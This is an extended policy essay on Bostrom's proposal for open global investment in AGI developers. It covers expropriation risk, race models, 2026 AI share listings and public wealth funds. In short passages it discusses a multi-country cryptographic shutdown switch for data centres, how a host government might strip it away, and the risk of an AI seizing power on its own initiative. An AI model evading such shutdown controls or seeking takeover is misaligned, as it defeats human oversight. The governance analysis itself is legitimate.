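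Shareholders must also pay for their shares. Someone who buys $1,000 of AGI Corp at a fair price gains only if the company does better than the market expected, because the price already includes the expected part of the windfall, and that money goes to the seller. If the market opened to the world late, new investors would share only in later unexpected gains and losses, while founders and early investors would keep most of the increase in value up to that point.

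### What the host government has to promise

The host government must keep the power to stop AGI Corp and also convince foreign investors that it will never use that power to expropriate them. This is difficult because a shareholder in Shanghai would have trouble telling whether an order to halt development was a sensible precaution or a way to push down the share price before a forced sale.

Taxes raise the same problem. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom accepted that a government could add ten percentage points to the tax on incomes or gains above $1 trillion, but said that rates close to 100% would be confiscation. He did not say at what rate a tax becomes confiscation.

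The American government already has many ways to take a company's value without taking its shares. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company put government orders first and, in extreme cases, control the price. A federal committee that reviews foreign investment can block a foreign buyer from acquiring control, and sometimes a large minority stake. It can also limit foreign owners' votes and their access to information. China would struggle to buy 20% of AGI Corp unless Washington waived some of these rules, and Bostrom says countries on poor terms with the United States might need special waivers or encouragement.

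Bostrom also thinks AI may advance too quickly for ordinary regulation, so government officials might have to work inside the company or meet its managers constantly. That could make the company safer, but it would leave foreign shareholders more dependent on the host government's goodwill.

### Would the safeguards survive an emergency?

The safeguards would have to hold in roughly these conditions: war seems close, AGI Corp has just built a system that could decide the outcome, and the host government wants to control the system alone and stop its enemy from profiting.

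Public pledges would probably fail first, since leaders can cite national security to justify breaking them. Treaties would last a little longer because Congress would have to pass a law to override them, but a frightened Congress could do that quickly. The McMahon Act is a discouraging precedent, because Congress used it to cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, a close ally, in peacetime, and a rival could expect worse treatment in a crisis.

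Constitutional protection is stronger, but Bostrom lists exceptions, mostly from emergencies. During the Depression the government cancelled promises to pay debts in gold, and a creditor who sued lost 5–4 in the Supreme Court. Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War, and Congress did not compensate the survivors until 1988. The Trading with the Enemy Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act have allowed presidents to freeze or seize foreign assets. Owners have often had access to judicial review, compensation or an international claims process afterwards.

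A foreign shareholder might therefore recover money after years in court. That could satisfy a pension fund, but not a state that bought shares to have a say in how AGI was used. Compensation has not satisfied the Sioux, from whom the American military seized the Black Hills in the 1870s in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded them $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money ever since because they want the land.

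Influential domestic shareholders would offer more protection against nationalisation of the whole company than against a seizure aimed only at foreigners. Suppose foreigners own 40% of a company worth $5 trillion, and the government makes them sell to Americans at half price. The American buyers gain $1 trillion. The domestic elite that was supposed to defend property rights would have a strong reason to support the seizure, although some of its members might worry about being next.

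Keeping assets abroad would make a seizure less rewarding. If half the data centres were overseas, the host government could seize only half of the company's computing power. But it would need only one copy of the AI system, which it could run on that half. Storing copies abroad also gives thieves more places to attack. Other countries could seize the assets on their own soil as some compensation, but a country that owned shares and hosted nothing would have none.

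The most forceful proposal is to let foreign governments shut down the American data centres. Several countries would each hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to send the centres regular messages, and the centres would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed messages from four, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the centres down.

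This threat would be weaker if the host government seized only one rival's shares, because that rival would have to persuade five other countries to halt a company in which their own holdings were still safe. The host government would also physically control the American centres, so the locks would need to withstand its best engineers for as long as the dispute lasted. A government preparing for war would probably not leave a switch for its most important weapon in foreign hands. It would try to remove the switch early, which would at least give other countries some warning.

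Combining several safeguards, as Bostrom suggests, would make expropriation slower, costlier and more visible. That might prevent it in an ordinary political dispute.

### What a rival would do with its shares

Bostrom concedes that shares would not now make America's rivals give up their own projects. He claims only that rivals would have somewhat less reason to compete than if AGI were developed by a national project or a private company in which they could not invest.

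The race model from Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. In the earlier example, the leader chose a safety level of 0.25 with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8. If half of that enmity is about lost income and half about control, a follower that owns 20% of the leader recovers a fifth of the lost income, and its enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The leader's safety level then rises only to about 0.28.

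In the same model, doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise safety to 0.5. The measures that hold back AGI Corp's competitors might therefore improve safety more than selling its shares would. But keeping chips from Chinese companies would persuade the Chinese government that it needs its own AI industry. If its enmity rose to 1 as a result, safety would be 0.4, still higher than with the share sales. The calculation assumes that the chip restrictions double the lead and that the rival does not retaliate in some other way.

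In Bostrom's more hopeful case, where everyone can see that racing carries an extreme risk of catastrophe, governments would hold back mainly out of fear. A government that believed its own project was likely to kill its citizens would have reason to stop even if it owned no shares. Shares could still help it justify the decision at home, because it would have a stake in AGI companies.

### A national laboratory or an international one

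The main alternative in Washington is a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Bostrom objects that this would require enormous public funding, exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership, and give the security services control of the technology. Under open investment, the company and the host government can each veto dangerous work. But the government might not tolerate the company's veto in an emergency, and both would have a financial interest in going ahead.

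An international laboratory could follow the example of CERN, the physics centre that several European governments built together. Bostrom grants that this might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers, but he doubts it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world or move as fast as a company. It also wouldn't stop national and commercial projects from continuing alongside it, unless governments agreed to ban them. If they were ready to do that, he suggests, they might also be ready to rely on AGI Corp. He admits this may be wrong, since China might close its own projects for a joint government project but not for an American company.

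Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries held shares. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight founding partners would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be divided among all countries in good standing, half of it equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

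A country stays in good standing if it does not train very large AI models without permission or attack member countries. If every country qualified, one with a sixth of the world's people would receive just under 0.9% of the equity for free, worth about $43 billion in a $5 trillion project. The country would also get promises that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

That stake is far smaller than the 20% that Bostrom would let a country buy, but under Forethought's plan, a country loses its free shares and its access to AI-related trade if it builds its own frontier AI without permission. Under Bostrom's proposal, a country could buy a fifth of AGI Corp and use the dividends to fund a competing laboratory. To discourage such racing, Bostrom could attach Forethought's condition to the shares with extra votes.

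A large problem for both plans is how to stop the United States from taking everything once AGI works. Forethought would put half of the data centres outside America, give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that shut the data centres down, and split the encrypted AI among those countries, if technically feasible. It tentatively prefers an international project but worries that one might bring more bureaucracy, worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private companies would.

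### Objections from readers

Bostrom answered several critics in a long online discussion of the paper. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that the model would make founders and early investors immensely rich even if they had increased the danger to everyone else. He said he had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to that danger. At the listing price, the company was worth 1,500 times as much. Bostrom replied that these people had followed the existing rules, that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards, and that governments could still tax large fortunes more heavily. This is a reasonable argument against confiscation, but it is not a reason to adopt a plan that would probably increase those fortunes further.

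More buyers also make it cheaper for a company to raise capital, which it can spend on racing. Another reader suggested that governments should buy only existing shares on the stock market, so that their money goes to the previous owners instead of the company. This would help, but large government purchases could still push up the share price and make it easier for the company to raise money later.

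One critic thought that President Trump had made American guarantees worthless to foreign governments. Bostrom answered that foreigners still buy American assets and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds was not high by historical standards. If investors still trust American financial commitments and property law after losing faith in the country's other promises, that supports his choice of shares over treaties. But the comparison with bonds is weaker than it looks, because the United States has to keep borrowing and would suffer quickly if it cheated its lenders, while a government that had seized the winning AI company might never need foreign investors again.

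Others asked what would happen if the leading company were Chinese, since China protects investors less reliably. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would count as open global investment only if foreign owners had reasonably reliable protection, so the objection is about how likely that version is, not whether it would be good. His reply is logically fair, but the plan would do little if a Chinese company took the lead and foreign investors didn't trust the Chinese government.

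Bostrom had said that an AI trying to take over the world on its own initiative was a concern for every governance model. A member of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt AI development before superintelligence, replied that an agreed halt deals with this concern directly, because nobody would build such an AI. Bostrom had already told another opponent of AGI that anyone who wants to stop its development completely should prefer a different plan, and that he thinks people are more likely to align AI than to shut it down. Another reader offered a better defence of the one-company version, arguing that a developer without close competitors could slow down for safety without being overtaken.

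Another critic pointed out that the people who run a company can gain far more from it than its other shareholders do. The builders of a superintelligence could influence it to favour them over everyone else, including the other owners. Bostrom noted that officials, university heads and charity executives also abuse their positions, and that critics therefore need to show that companies are worse. He has a point, but outside shareholders cannot easily check what an AI has learned to value, and an accurate dividend payment does not prove that the managers have been honest about the AI's values.

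Share ownership could also weaken support for caution. One commenter warned that anyone who invests in a leading laboratory will lose money by supporting rules that reduce its value. Bostrom wants politicians and business leaders in many countries to own shares so that they will resist expropriation, but they may resist an expensive safety halt for the same reason. The best answer in his paper is that AGI would affect shareholders' lives as well as their dividends, so they should care about more than profit. This is most convincing when shareholders can see the danger. If the evidence is disputed, the owners of a $300 billion stake have a strong incentive to believe the engineers who say it is safe to continue.

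## Who can buy into the leading AI developers now

As of late 2026, Bostrom's claim that open global investment is close to the status quo looks about half right. Anyone with a brokerage account and enough money can buy shares in several leading developers. But outside shareholders can rarely outvote the founders, and banks kept Chinese institutions out of the year's two largest share sales.

| Developer | Who can buy shares | Who has the decisive votes | Notable foreign investors |
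|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the public, since November 2026 | its seven founders, and a trust that picks most directors | state funds of Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates; Samsung |
| OpenAI | private investors the company accepts | the OpenAI Foundation | SoftBank of Japan; MGX, a fund backed by the Emirates |
| xAI | the public, since June 2026, as part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Qatar's state fund; MGX; Kingdom Holding of Saudi Arabia |
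| Google | the public, through Alphabet | its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Norway's state fund |
| Meta | the public | Mark Zuckerberg | Norway's state fund |
| Alibaba | the public, in New York and Hong Kong | a partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors | many foreign funds |
| MiniMax | the public, in Hong Kong, since January 2026 | its founders | Abu Dhabi Investment Authority |

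### What a public share buys

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it and a few existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion for about 5.4% of the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), existing holders sold only 23.65 million of the shares, so about $79 billion went to Anthropic. Nearly all of the money therefore helped finance the race, an effect one of Bostrom's readers had wanted governments to avoid.

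Most of Anthropic's growth in value so far also came before ordinary savers could buy shares. The company was worth $461 million in its first funding round in 2021, and more than 300 investors bought in privately over the following years, as Singh reported in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. At the listing it was worth over 3,000 times its 2021 value. Early investors gained less than that because each round created new shares.

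Each public share carries one vote. Together, these ordinary shares hold 49.9% of general votes, and the founders' special share holds the rest. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, intended to have five independent trustees, chooses most of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus. Outside shareholders have no comparable power.

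A country that bought 20% of Anthropic in ordinary shares, the highest limit Bostrom suggests, would have roughly 14% of the votes. That is more than the 1.8% in his AGI Corp example, but the country would still be outvoted whenever most of the founders disagreed with it.

SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. It then went public at a value of about $1.8 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). SpaceX shareholders own rockets and satellites along with the AI, and the listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Google's founders have a little over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta. Musk, Google's founders and Zuckerberg all rely on shares with ten votes each.

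OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but said it could do some things more easily as a private company, as Eadicicco and Duffy reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026). It later delayed the listing and looked for another $30 billion from private investors, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). It may list next year. For now, most people can invest in OpenAI only indirectly, by buying shares in its listed investors, such as Microsoft or SoftBank.

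### Chinese investors in American developers

Anthropic's founders wrote in their prospectus that everyone who owns the stock "becomes part of that effort" to steer AI safely, according to CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026). But some banks refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, and others thought such orders unlikely to succeed, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. People involved partly blamed American rules on the arms trade, which list China alongside Iran and North Korea.

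SpaceX's banks had received similar instructions in June, when *China investors being shut out* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that several American AI listings were excluding Chinese investors. Those investors could buy SpaceX shares once trading began, and they can presumably do the same with Anthropic, but waiting meant paying more. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and ended the first day at $97.17 (Chong, *‘IPO and beyond’*).

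A few Chinese investors looked for a way around the exclusion. Gestión reports that the family office of one Chinese technology founder placed orders through a trust in the British Virgin Islands, and that others considered swaps, contracts that pay the gain or loss on a share without transferring the share. These arrangements might earn a private investor some money, but they would not reassure the Chinese government, which would own no part of them.

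The bankers relayed the restriction by word of mouth, and people involved doubted it would appear in formal guidance. An unwritten rule can change suddenly, which makes even a permitted purchase less attractive.

A larger Chinese stake would also be subject to US rules on foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign takeovers, can also review smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. It generally does not review passive investors with 10% of the votes or less. A Chinese state fund might therefore buy 1% of Anthropic on the open market without a review, but the 20% Bostrom has in mind would almost certainly prompt one.

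China's government has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, so it could pay $300 billion for a fifth of Anthropic. The bigger obstacle is that it would have to trust Washington not to freeze the shares afterwards, while the two governments are moving further apart. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected to both and promised "all necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

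A 1% stake would barely affect the race. In the race model, it would raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to only about 0.251, compared with about 0.28 for a 20% stake.

The stake would also not give China access to the technology. Anthropic does not offer its products in mainland China or Hong Kong and recently blocked access for people travelling there. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) adds that Anthropic warned investors that Washington could impose further restrictions and Beijing could retaliate. A Chinese shareholder would receive dividends from systems that Chinese companies and ministries could not use, and a government worried about falling behind would have as much reason as before to build its own.

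### American investors in Chinese developers

Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and two specialist developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek appears to remain private and controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from funding Chinese companies that train very large AI models or build AI for military use or mass surveillance. The rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so an American pension fund can buy Alibaba's shares but probably could not help finance a private laboratory such as DeepSeek. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its export blacklist, which restricts the company's access to American technology but does not in itself stop Americans from owning its shares.

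Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so Alibaba's foreign shareholders own a Cayman Islands company that controls some of the Chinese operations through contracts. These shareholders would have little protection if the Chinese government stopped tolerating those contracts. Chinese residents can convert up to $50,000 a year into foreign currency but may not use it to buy foreign shares, and Chinese funds need a state quota to invest abroad.

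In both directions, investors can mostly buy only small stakes in publicly listed companies. Governments restrict the early and influential stakes that might make a rival feel like a partner.

### Gulf states and Singapore

States friendly to Washington have had much better access. Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). The fund plans to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, nearly as much as its total current assets. MGX has bought into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so the Emirates have a financial interest in three competing developers.

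GIC, a Singaporean state fund, invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three rounds in under a year. Its stake was worth about $15 billion at the IPO price. GIC calls itself one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it owns only about 1% of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). If GIC holds only ordinary shares, it has about 0.7% of the votes.

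GIC also helps Anthropic in other ways, which may give it influence. It has helped to finance data centres and introduced Anthropic's managers to business leaders around the world. A company listens to a partner like that more than to most shareholders with a 1% stake, although it need not follow the partner's advice.

The Gulf investments are a small test of whether owning shares in AI developers reduces a state's wish to have its own AI, and so far they do not seem to have had that effect. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes Gulf states as building AI with money from their sovereign wealth funds, and the Emirates have developed their own Falcon models. But these countries are some way behind the leading developers, and they might have spent even more on their own models if they had owned no part of the American ones. The Gulf case is weak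 evidence about China, but it does not support the hope that owning shares would make China less interested in building its own AI.

### An ordinary saver in a poor country

Anthropic offered shares directly to small investors in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Switzerland and some other European countries. A teacher in Nigeria would have had to wait for trading to begin, find a broker with access to American shares, and pay for currency conversion.

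One share cost $97 at the end of the first day and represented about one 18-billionth of the company. If Anthropic someday earned $1 trillion in a year and paid all of it out, that share would bring in about $55 before tax, assuming the company had issued no more shares. This would be an excellent return, but $97 is a lot of money in much of the world, and few people with only that much in savings should put it all into one company.

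An index fund would be safer, but it would put much less of the teacher's money into Anthropic. Suppose the fund tracks $100 trillion of freely tradable shares and initially counts only the Anthropic shares sold in the offering. Of every $100 the teacher invests, about 8 cents goes into Anthropic. If Anthropic's value then rises tenfold, she gains 73 cents. If all of Anthropic's shares became freely tradable, the fund would put in $1.50, and the same rise would gain her $13.50. In either case, the fund's manager would cast the shareholder votes.

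The teacher could also own a little of Anthropic by buying shares in Alphabet, whose Anthropic stake is worth about $149 billion. If Alphabet were worth $4 trillion, $100 of its shares would include about $3.70 of Anthropic. She would have no say in Anthropic, because Alphabet's shares in it carry no voting rights.

A government could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot save. If Nigeria's government owned a stake as large as GIC's, it would be worth about $65 per Nigerian. A country's stake would have to be far larger to replace lost wages or taxes.

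### Competitors and suppliers that own one another

Some of the largest stakes belong to other technology companies.

| Holder | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | nearly 10%, worth $149 billion | no known stake |
| Amazon | close to 11%, worth $159 billion | invested in 2026 |
| Microsoft | agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion | roughly 27% in October 2025, probably less since |
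| Nvidia | agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion | invested in 2026 |

The figures for Alphabet and Amazon come from Financial Express, and the figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic come from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI sought $110 billion in February 2026 with support from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026). Alphabet has owned part of SpaceX since 2015, so it now also has a stake in xAI.

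Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* reports that seven technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. These shares carry no general voting rights.

Google and Anthropic compete directly, so Alphabet's stake in Anthropic should slightly weaken Google's motive to win. In the earlier two-laboratory example, a 10% stake in the competitor would cut the value of a safety shortcut from 10 to 9. Microsoft's larger stake in OpenAI gives it more reason to accept losing to OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic would receive nothing comparable if Google won.

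The suppliers also earn money from the race. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes puts Anthropic's planned spending at $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft.

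Much of what these companies invest may therefore come back to them as sales. They have good reason to want Anthropic to survive and to keep buying computing power. Nvidia is an extreme case, because it sells chips to most of the competitors and owns parts of several. It has fairly little reason to care which of them wins, but a general slowdown would reduce its sales to all of them.

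## Public wealth funds that would hold AI company shares

People with no savings cannot buy shares in Anthropic or Alphabet, but their government could hold some for them. A public wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets for citizens and may pay them dividends. During 2026, OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all spoke in favour of giving Americans a stake in AI companies, though they differed widely on how large it should be. As of early December, no such fund existed.

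### From a policy paper to a 5% offer

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together where the starting money would come from. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to a passage that Futurism quotes. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory". In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it later announced grants to 14 outside projects that would test or build on them.

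Sam Altman had been making a more direct offer in private since early 2025, when he first suggested a government shareholding to Trump, according to the NOTUS report that revealed the talks, *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Semafor described his idea as a cross between Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for American children.

On 2 June, Sanders announced a bill to put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a new state fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Two days later, NOTUS reported that senior officials had discussed a voluntary version, perhaps with a dividend for every household. Trump confirmed the next day that he was interested, telling reporters that Americans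 could benefit from AI's success and that "by doing that, they're going to like it better".

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted every leading American developer to give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's own 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The discussions were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

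Other developers did not join quickly. NOTUS's source said in June that Anthropic was not discussing giving shares to the government. After the July report, none of the other companies had said whether they would take part, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. In October Anthropic announced its own fund instead. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded by promising one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027.

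By early December nobody had announced a deal on the 5% plan, and nobody seems to have formally withdrawn it. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), from late November, refers to it only as something Altman had discussed. Congress had not passed Sanders's tax. By then Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia but had not raised it with the company. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that Nvidia did not need government aid.

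*President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, from the free-market Cato Institute, recounts that the White House wanted a sovereign wealth fund, realised it would need Congress, and began acquiring stakes one deal at a time. Cato counted deals with 41 companies, 22 of which had only been announced. OpenAI could perhaps hand over shares in the same way, but citizens would have no right to a dividend without a law creating the fund.

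### How Alaska's fund works

Alaska owns the oil under state land and charges companies a royalty for extracting it. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of those royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state may not spend the principal. Each year it can withdraw roughly 5% of the fund's average value over recent years, and the legislature divides that money between public services and a dividend. Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year can claim the dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

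The principal is well protected, but the state can cut the dividend. Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half in 2016 to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he had the power to do so. A federal fund would need similar protection for its principal, which an ordinary law could not provide because a later Congress could repeal it.

Donated AI shares would also differ from oil royalties. Alaska has a legal right to its royalties, whereas Altman's plan depends on companies agreeing to donate shares. Alaska invests its oil money in assets that have little to do with oil, so its residents still receive a dividend when the oil price falls. A fund that kept its AI shares would depend on a handful of companies in one industry, some of which spend far more than they earn and pay no dividends. To pay citizens anything soon, the fund would have to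 sell shares.

The fund could sell most of its AI shares at once and buy a broad mix of assets. Its payments would be steadier, but it would give up most of any windfall, which is the main reason to hold AI shares. OpenAI's paper favours diversified assets, while the reported talks were about donated shares. No published terms set out how the fund would choose between them.

Alaska's fund is also large for its population, with more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each. A fund for all Americans would need more than $34 trillion to match that. For a 5% stake in the AI companies to be worth that much, the companies would have to be worth about $680 trillion, almost six times what the world economy produces in a year.

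### What each person would receive

A 5% stake in a company worth $1.4 trillion, slightly less than Anthropic's value at its listing, would be worth $70 billion. That comes to about $200 for each US resident or $8.50 for each person on Earth. A fund could pay out those sums only once, by selling all its shares. If it instead paid out 5% of its value each year, as Alaska's fund does, each US resident would receive about $10 a year.

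The fund would be larger if it held shares in more companies. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion.

| What the fund owns | Total value | Value per US resident | Yearly payment per US resident | Value per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $200 | $10 | $8.50 |
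| 5% of six large companies | $800 billion | $2,300 | $120 | $97 |
| 50% of Anthropic and OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | $4,000 | $200 | $167 |

The last row applies Sanders's rate to Anthropic's listing value and OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. It does not account for the fall in share prices that such a tax would probably cause.

Hill and Menke read Altman's plan as a fund that would gradually sell everything. If it sold a tenth of its shares each year while prices rose by 10% a year, it would be empty after a decade and would have raised about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $410 a year for each American. They think this is far too little, since Social Security, the state pension system, will need another $2.6 trillion by 2032 to maintain its benefits. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion and contributes more to the Norwegian budget than oil profits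 do.

Closing a pension deficit is a demanding standard for an AI dividend, since a smaller payment can still be useful. A family of four that received $120 per person would have an extra $480 a year, though this would not replace the wages from a lost job.

The payments could grow a great deal in a windfall. If one company earned $1.2 trillion in a year and paid it all out, a 5% stake would bring in $60 billion, or about $175 for each American. Leaving taxes aside, the Windfall Clause would take only $10.8 billion of the same profit. It would collect more than the 5% stake once annual profit passed about $1.5 trillion, because its rates rise with profit.

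### The case for a public stake

If AI does more of the work, a larger part of national income will go to whoever owns the AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* therefore argues that governments should spread ownership. Owning shares can benefit the public before an AI company makes a profit. A government could instead tax AI profits and pay cash to citizens, but that tax would collect nothing from a company that makes a loss, even if investors value it at over a trillion dollars.

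The Intel deal shows how this could work. In August 2025 the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. Most of that was grant money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). By June 2026, NOTUS reported, the share price had risen fourfold. With an ordinary grant, taxpayers would not have shared in that gain or in any loss.

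Supporters also hope a fund would help win public consent for AI. NOTUS cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and describes local opposition to data centres as a threat to the industry. A dividend might soften that opposition, but people who take the money would not necessarily be accepting the danger, and $10 a year would not be a good reason for them to stop asking for safety rules.

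Critics suspect that the companies are offering shares to weaken opposition. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, objects that a 5% fund is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage AI would do. Hype would be the smaller problem, since donated shares that become worthless cost the public little unless the government tries to rescue the companies.

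### Owning the companies it regulates

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules if they reduced the value of its investment. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the same problem would arise when officials decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Officials already make such decisions. According to Tom's Hardware, the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 days before the 5% offer became public.

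If a safety delay cut the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 10%, a fund with 5% of its shares would lose $7 billion, or about $20 per American. That loss is small compared with the harm a dangerous model could do, but people would see the share price fall immediately and would not see any disaster the delay prevented.

The federal government already has some conflict of interest in regulating AI companies, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a company paid out everything left after tax, a 5% stake would raise the government's take from 21 cents of each dollar of profit to about 25 cents. If the tax revenue doesn't sway a regulator, the extra four cents probably won't either. With Sanders's 50% stake, the government would collect about 60 cents, and the temptation to regulate leniently would be much larger.

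A stake that large would also let the government control the companies. This is part of its appeal to Sanders, who does not want "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" to dictate how AI changes human life. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that he has also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, and that it remains in committee. A government that shared his views could use its votes to stop dangerous work, but a later government would inherit the shares and might let that work continue for the sake of dividends.

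Favouritism may be a more immediate danger than lax safety rules. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling for its chief executive to resign, so Intel had reasons to agree other than the price. If OpenAI gave shares and Anthropic refused, officials would gain financially from treating OpenAI better.

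Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman proposes, would largely remove that bias, but the government would still have a reason to protect the established companies from newcomers. Non-voting shares and independent managers would make political interference harder, and the government's Intel shares already come without board seats. But even with all these measures, the fund would still gain when AI companies grow faster.

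Shared ownership could also make bailouts more likely. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with a large stake would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. Some progressives in the House of Representatives, also worried about bailouts, drafted a resolution in October that would have Congress refuse extra money to AI companies facing collapse, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. A wealth fund could come with a clear ban on bailouts, but Congress might abandon the ban once millions of voters held an interest in the companies.

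### A national fund in an international race

A fund for Americans does not change foreign governments' incentive to race, and it may strengthen the American government's. In the earlier two-laboratory example, a safety shortcut raised the chance of winning a prize of 100 by ten percentage points. If one laboratory is American and the other Chinese, a shortcut by the American laboratory is worth 2.1 to the American government through corporate tax alone, about 2.5 if the government also owns 5% of the laboratory, and about 6 if it owns half.

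Citizens would have a similar but weak reason to want their own country's AI companies to win. Few people would change their vote over a dividend of $10 a year, so the fear that dividends will sway voters is as doubtful as the hope that they will win voters' consent. Officials may respond more strongly to an $800 billion fund and the spending it could pay for.

A large public stake could reduce racing between American companies. In the earlier race-model example, if both companies value the public's gain nearly as highly as their own, a 50% stake raises the winner's safety from 0.25 to 0.45, while a 5% donation raises it only to 0.26. Sanders's plan has an advantage over a voluntary clause because it is a tax, so the leading company could not refuse to take part. But Chinese companies would not pay the tax, and the model gives no reason to expect them to slow down.

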